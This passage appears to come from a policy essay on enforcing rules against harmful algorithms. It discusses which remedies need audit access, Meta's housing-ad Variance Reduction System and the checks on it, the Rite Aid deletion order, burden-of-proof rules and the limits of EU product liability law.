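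A British minister told Parliament in January 2026 that the ICO sets its own staffing levels, according to Parallel Parliament's *Information Commissioner's Office* (2026). If the ICO has too few data scientists, that is partly because of whom it has chosen to hire.

In other cases, the law limits regulators more than their resources do. Hiring more data scientists would not yet allow an EU market surveillance authority to check a credit model against the AI Act's high-risk rules, and a bigger budget would not allow the FTC to investigate a bank's model.

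New York City's experience with hiring audits suggests that the city department lacked will, or at least organisation. The department blamed limited resources, and more staff would surely have helped. But it declined to look for violations without a complaint, even though using the workbook it already had would have required few resources.

The will to enforce the law is also hard to separate from the money to do it when politicians control the budget. The cuts at the CFPB reduced the number of cases its staff could finish, but the administration that made them wanted fewer cases, so restoring the budget without changing the leadership might achieve little.

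I think money matters most where a regulator already has good powers and wants to use them, as the Dutch authority did when it lacked the staff to draft a sanction quickly. The ICO's new power to make companies pay for an expert's report may help in such cases. Legislators who want to know whether a regulator is limited by staff, legal power or willingness could ask it to publish each year how many cases it dropped for lack of staff, how many it dropped for lack of legal power, and how many credible complaints it chose not to pursue.

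## Which remedies depend on audit access, and which can do without it?

Some remedies require far more inside knowledge than others. A regulator can order a benefits agency to reconsider one claim without seeing the agency's model, but to order a redesign, it has to measure what the model does before and after the change. Lawmakers can reduce the need for access by banning a practice or by making companies prove that they acted lawfully, but someone still has to notice when a company breaks the ban and check the proof it offers.

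| Remedy | What the regulator must know to order it | What shows that the company complied |
|---|---|---|
| Correcting or deleting an inference | What the company inferred about the person, and why it is wrong or unlawful | Her record after the model's next run, and the records of firms that received the inference |
| Reversing a decision | Who was affected, and the facts that should have decided the case | The new decision and the reasons for it |
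| Compensation | A breach, a loss and the link between them | Proof of payment |
| Redesign | The size of the harm, and a target that would reduce it | Repeated measurements of the results |
| Model deletion | Which models the company built with the unlawful data | A search for copies, backups and later models, including at other firms |
| A ban on a use | That the use is unlawful or too dangerous | No sign of the use in contracts, records or tests |

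### Remedies for individual people

A lender that deletes a wrong score may recreate it the next night if it runs the same model on the same data. The regulator therefore has to check the record again after the next run, but it doesn't need the model's weights.

Reversing a decision can take even less access. A woman whose benefit stopped because of a fraud score can show her receipts, and an official can decide her claim again without the score. To extend this to everyone the model flagged, the regulator needs a list of names and the agency needs staff. At two hours per case, reviewing the 5,750 people flagged in the earlier fraud example would take about seven officials a year.

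A fresh decision helps only if the people making it are fairer than the model. *Strengthening legal protection against discrimination by algorithms and artificial intelligence* describes a British medical school that used a program to select applicants in the 1980s. The program had learned from the staff's earlier choices, and it discriminated against women and people from immigrant backgrounds because the staff had done so. Sending rejected applicants back to the same staff might have changed little.

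Compensation doesn't always require an explanation of the model. In May 2023 the EU Court of Justice ruled on a €1,000 claim against the Austrian postal service, which had used an algorithm to estimate people's political leanings from social and demographic data. The claimant was upset to learn that the algorithm had linked him to a political party. The Court held that a breach of the GDPR does not by itself entitle anyone to compensation; a claimant must also show damage, though it need not be serious. The man had to prove the breach, his distress and the link between them, but not how the algorithm worked.

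Governments can also pay a flat sum. In December 2020 the Dutch government promised €30,000 to each parent harmed in the childcare benefits scandal, without asking for proof of the exact loss. Parents who had lost more could apply for extra money if they documented their losses.

### The redesign of Meta's housing advertisements

Even if a landlord chooses a broad, neutral audience for a Facebook advertisement, Meta's algorithm may show it mostly to one group because it predicts that they are more likely to click. In June 2022 the US Justice Department accused Meta of discriminating in this way and settled the case. *United States v. Meta Platforms*, the department's case summary, records that Meta paid $115,054, then the maximum penalty under the Fair Housing Act. Meta also had to build a Variance Reduction System (VRS) to make the people who saw a housing advertisement more closely match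 those eligible to see it.

The settlement measures the mismatch for each advertisement as

variance = ½ × the sum, over all groups, of | share of eligible views − share of actual views |

A group's share of eligible views is its share of all the advertisements that the eligible users saw in the previous 30 days. If men and women each have 50% of the eligible views, but men get 40% of an advertisement's actual views and women get 60%, the variance is ½ × (10% + 10%) = 10%. This is different from variance as defined in statistics.

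The VRS reduces the mismatch by changing bids. Each time Meta can show someone an advertisement, it holds an auction. An advertisement's value in the auction is its bid multiplied by the chance of a click or other response, plus a quality score. Suppose a housing advertisement has a bid of $2, a 3% chance of a click and a quality score of 0.01. Its value is 0.07, so it loses to a rival worth 0.08. If the person belongs to a group that has seen too little of the advertisement, the VRS might raise the bid to $2.50. The value then rises to 0.085, and the housing advertisement wins.

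In January 2023 the parties agreed what percentage of housing advertisements had to stay within a variance of 10% or 5%. Guidehouse's *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2024) gives the results for May to August 2024:

| Group and limit | Target, 300 or more views | Result | Target, over 1,000 views | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sex, 10% | 90.2% | 93.7% | 91.7% | 95.1% |
| Sex, 5% | 78.3% | 86.3% | 84.5% | 89.0% |
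| Estimated race, 10% | 80.1% | 83.8% | 81.0% | 85.5% |
| Estimated race, 5% | 56.8% | 64.0% | 61.0% | 68.8% |

Meta met every target. Guidehouse, a consulting firm that Meta proposed and paid with the Justice Department's consent, recalculated the percentages and got exactly the same figures. But it worked from totals that Meta supplied for each advertisement. It had no data on individual users, so it tested Meta's method on artificial data.

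Those tests showed that the results were sensitive to how Meta estimates race. Meta uses BISG with the 50% cut-off discussed earlier. Random labelling errors shrink the measured variance, so fewer advertisements may have met the racial limits than the table suggests. Guidehouse considered the cut-off reasonable because regulators and researchers commonly use it.

### What the targets left out

The settlement counts views rather than individual viewers. *Addressing Discrimination in Social Media Ad Delivery* (Ebadolahi, 2025) gives the example of an advertisement that 100 men see once each and one woman sees 100 times. By the settlement's measure, this delivery would be perfectly equal.

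The target also gives every advertisement the same weight, however many people see it. *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (Imana, Shen and colleagues, 2025) calculated how much this could matter, using about 33,000 political advertisements on Meta's platforms. The 81% target for race allows 19% of advertisements to exceed the limit. If those were the most viewed 19%, they would account for 79% of all views. The paper doesn't claim that Meta did this, but Guidehouse's check of the percentages would not have revealed it.

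Imana and colleagues also tested the system from outside, as ordinary customers. They ran 36 pairs of identical ads, for products such as golf and hair care, and declared one ad in each pair to be a housing ad so that Meta would apply the VRS to it. They spent $20 on each ad, or $1,440 in total.

In all 18 pairs that measured race, the variance was above 10% without the system and below 10% with it. Part of this result is circular, because Meta does not publish the eligible shares and the researchers estimated them from the average delivery of the advertisements that had gone through the VRS. Still, the system made the audiences of advertisements that appeal to different groups more similar.

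With the system on, an advertisement reached 9.8% fewer people on average, and reaching each person cost 12% more. In four of six comparisons for the hair product, the advertisement reached fewer people in both groups. A landlord with a fixed budget would therefore reach fewer people, possibly including fewer from the group the settlement was meant to help.

Meta had voluntarily extended the system to job and credit advertisements, where it seemed to do much less. Black users accounted for 60–65% of the hair product advertisement's views without the system, 43–44% when the researchers declared it a housing advertisement, and 55–60% when they declared it a job or credit advertisement. This comparison used only one advertisement, repeated with three audiences, but the difference was consistent.

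Guidehouse had figures for every housing advertisement, but it could not have found the rise in costs because Meta gave it no cost data. Imana and colleagues found the rise with a small budget and no inside access, but they could not calculate what share of all housing advertisements met the targets. A regulator that orders a redesign therefore needs checks both with and without inside access. It should also set targets for the number of people reached, require that no group's access falls, and set separate targets for large and small advertisers.

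When the Justice Department announced the targets, it expected court oversight to last until 27 June 2026. That date has passed, and it is unclear whether Meta still runs the system. In May 2026, *Into the Unknown* (2026) still described it as handling advertisements for housing, jobs and credit. ConductAtlas (2026), a service that tracks changes to companies' web pages, recorded only trivial edits to Meta's help page on these categories between 28 June and 1 August. This suggests the rules for advertisers stayed the same, but it does not show how Meta now delivers the advertisements. Anyone could find out more by repeating the paired test.

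### Model deletion and the Rite Aid order

A *model deletion order* requires a company to destroy a model built with unlawfully obtained or used data. The FTC obtained one against the photo app Everalbum in 2021, after the company trained facial recognition on its users' pictures. To order deletion, a regulator has to know which data went into which model, but it doesn't have to show that the model is inaccurate or biased.

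The American pharmacy chain Rite Aid used facial recognition to look for suspected shoplifters in hundreds of stores from 2012 to 2020, according to VentureBeat's *FTC bans Rite Aid from using facial recognition surveillance for five years*. The FTC alleged that the company had not tested the system's accuracy and that staff had falsely accused innocent customers. According to the complaint, one person's picture set off more than 900 alerts in five days, at over 130 stores across the country. Most of those alerts must have been wrong, and an investigator could establish this from the alert log without examining the model.

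The December 2023 settlement barred Rite Aid from using facial recognition for surveillance for five years. The FTC also required it to delete the pictures and any algorithms developed from them, and to direct third parties to do the same. Biometric Update's *Rite Aid's proposed biometrics ban would sideline it for 5 years* reports that Rite Aid denied wrongdoing and said it had stopped using the software more than three years earlier.

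Rite Aid had 45 days to delete the pictures and 60 days to identify the firms that had received them and tell those firms to delete them too, according to HIPAA Journal. It also had to confirm the deletion to the FTC in writing (Hogan Lovells' *AI governance and biometric privacy takeaways from the FTC's Rite Aid settlement*). A written confirmation is useful because a false one can lead to penalties, but it is still the company's own account. An inspector who searches the company's servers may find a forgotten copy but can't prove that no copy exists.

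Checking is harder still when other firms have received the data or the model's results. Suppose a software supplier mixed a retailer's pictures with millions of others and trained a new model on them. Deleting the pictures would not change the new model. An auditor could test whether it recognises the deleted faces unusually well, but this would show only that they were probably used to train it. Or suppose another shop copied the name of a "suspected shoplifter" into its own list. The entry contains no picture or code, so nobody can tell that a deleted model produced it unless the shop recorded where it came from.

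Complete deletion also becomes less likely as more firms receive the data. If ten firms received it and each independently has a 90% chance of deleting everything, the chance that all ten do so is 0.9¹⁰, or 35%. The order doesn't bind the recipients, as with the firms that bought General Motors' driving records. A regulator could improve those odds if it had a list of recipients, hashes of the files they received, and the power to inspect some of the recipients.

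The ban was easier to check because inspectors could look for cameras, software contracts and staff instructions. Rite Aid closed its last stores in October 2025, so it is unlikely to break the ban now, but inspectors also have few people left to ask what happened to the pictures.

### Justifying an inference before using it

All these remedies come after the harm. *A Right to Reasonable Inferences* (Wachter and Mittelstadt, 2018) proposes making companies justify "high risk inferences" before using them. These are inferences that damage privacy or reputation, and inferences that are hard to verify but influence important decisions. The category is separate from the AI Act's list of high-risk systems.

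A company would have to explain:

- why it is acceptable to draw an inference from these data at all
- why the inference is relevant and acceptable for this purpose or decision
- whether the data and methods are accurate and statistically reliable

People could later challenge an inference that they thought unreasonable.

A regulator that considered shopping hours an unacceptable basis for refusing a loan could reject a lender's plan to infer credit risk from the hours at which people shop online. It could do so from a written description of the plan, without proving that the model was biased or obtaining any applicant's score. A regulator might have rejected Toeslagen's use of nationality in the same way, because the tax administration could have checked lawful residence directly.

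Reliability is harder to judge from the lender's own account. If the lender reports that its model is right 85% of the time, someone has to ask how it measured this, on whom, and whether the figure is lower for some groups. A company could also decide that its inference is not high-risk and write no justification. The proposal would therefore reduce the number of models a regulator has to test, but the regulator would need access to test the rest. The EU has not adopted the right in this form.

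### When the employer has to prove its innocence

EU equality law has a way of dealing with secrecy that predates machine learning. In the 1980s the Danish manufacturer Danfoss paid workers in the same grade the same basic wage, then added individual supplements based on criteria such as flexibility, training and seniority. Employees didn't know how the company had applied these criteria to them. Their union compared the pay of 157 workers and found that men earned 6.85% more on average than women in the same grades.

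In 1989 the EU Court of Justice held that an employer must prove its pay system is not discriminatory if the system is "totally lacking in transparency" and a woman shows that women earn less on average than men across a relatively large number of employees. The employer knew how it set pay supplements, and would lose if it could not or would not explain them.

The ruling applies well to opaque hiring models. Suppose a union collects results from 200 men and 200 women with similar qualifications, and finds that the employer interviewed 20% of the men and 10% of the women. Chance alone would produce a gap this large less than 1% of the time. If a court accepted the sample as fair, the employer would have to justify the model's criteria. An employer that had bought the model from a secretive vendor would then have a strong reason to demand information in its next contract.

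This kind of presumption mainly replaces proof that the treatment was unlawful, which is one of the five facts a remedy requires. But the claimant still needs the group figures. At Danfoss, colleagues belonged to a union that could compare their pay. People who apply for loans online don't know one another, so they can't easily make a similar comparison.

The EU Court of Justice has eased this problem only slightly. A German company twice rejected Galina Meister, a software engineer of Russian origin, without an interview. The court ruled in 2012 that she had no right to know whom the company hired instead, but that a national court could count the refusal to tell her as one of the facts suggesting discrimination. A later EU law on equal pay goes further, generally requiring an employer that has not met its duties to disclose pay information to prove that it did not discriminate. Legislators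 could apply the same rule when records about a hiring or credit model are missing.

### What the product liability rules leave out

The EU's new Product Liability Directive covers products put on the market after 9 December 2026, and it counts software, including AI, as a product. An injured person can claim compensation from the manufacturer without proving negligence. If she presents enough evidence to make her claim plausible, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence it holds, while protecting trade secrets.

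If the company fails to disclose the evidence, the court must presume that the product was defective. It must also presume a defect, or the link between the defect and the damage, if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant has shown that the defect or link is likely. The company can try to rebut either presumption.

If software infers from a scan that a patient's lump is harmless, and her cancer goes untreated for a year as a result, she could ask the court to order the manufacturer to disclose its test results. She would not have to explain how the software reached its conclusion, and a regulator would not need to have audited it.

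Most of the harms discussed so far get no such help, because the Directive compensates only for death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property, and the loss of data that people don't use for work. It leaves out:

- purely financial losses, such as those from a refused loan, a lost job or a higher insurance premium
- discrimination
- invasions of privacy, such as revealing a pregnancy

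Someone wrongly accused of fraud because of a model's output might have a product liability claim if she developed depression and a doctor diagnosed it. She would still need to convince a court that the software was unsafe, not just inaccurate. She would probably have no such claim if a tax office had built the model for its own use, because the rules cover products supplied commercially.

In 2022 the European Commission proposed an AI liability directive with rules on disclosure and presumptions for fault-based claims. It could have helped people seeking damages for discrimination, but the Commission withdrew it in 2025. These claimants have to rely on data protection, equality and consumer law, where the rules on evidence differ.

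### Bans and the case against relying on audits

The AI Now Institute argues that policymakers have put too much faith in audits, impact assessments and access to data. It says these measures leave researchers and affected communities, who have the fewest resources, to find the harm, while companies control access to the evidence. Companies can treat an audit as a routine expense, and some sell auditing tools themselves. Much of this criticism applies to New York's hiring law, which requires employers to publish a ratio but sets no minimum.

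AI Now's deeper objection is that audits can displace firm limits on what companies may do. An audit might show that software infers job applicants' emotions equally well for men and women, without anyone asking whether an employer should infer emotions at all. The AI Act settles that question in advance by banning such software at work, even if it is accurate and has no fairness gap.

People can check some bans without inside access. Meta's *Special Ad Categories* (2026) explains that housing advertisers in the United States may not select an audience by sex or postcode, and that the system returns an error if they try. Anyone with an advertising account could test this in minutes. But banning an input does not stop a model from using proxies. Meta had restricted such options before the 2022 settlement, and the Justice Department still objected to what its delivery algorithm did after those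 restrictions.

The same problem arises in insurance. Since December 2012, following a ruling by the EU Court of Justice, insurers in the EU have had to charge men and women with the same risk details the same premiums. An investigator can test this by requesting quotes for two applicants who differ only in sex. But if an insurer charges builders more than nurses, the investigator needs its claims data to judge whether occupation reflects a real difference in risk or serves mainly as a proxy for sex.

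Some bans work because officials already have access. California's ban on using driving data to set car insurance rates seems to have protected the state's drivers from General Motors' data sales. Insurers there need approval before they change their rates, so officials can examine the factors behind them in advance. The ban also meant that investigators only had to find out whether insurers had ordered reports based on the data, rather than whether those reports predicted accidents fairly.

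AI Now does not reject every inspection. It contrasts broad audits with investigations, such as the British inquiry into Clearview AI, in which regulators test a company against a clear legal standard and also use other evidence, such as executives' testimony. AI Now's argument is therefore strongest against laws that order an audit without defining what counts as failure, and much weaker against giving regulators access to enforce a limit.

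A court applying a presumption needs similar expertise once the company answers. Suppose women at a firm earn 7% less than men, and the employer replies that its pay model rewards experience, which the men have more of. If women still earn 5% less than men with the same experience, experience explains only about 2 of the 7 percentage points. Without the pay records and someone who can make this comparison, the court may accept a poor explanation. The presumption still helps the claimant, because the employer loses if the records are missing or the analysis is inconclusive.
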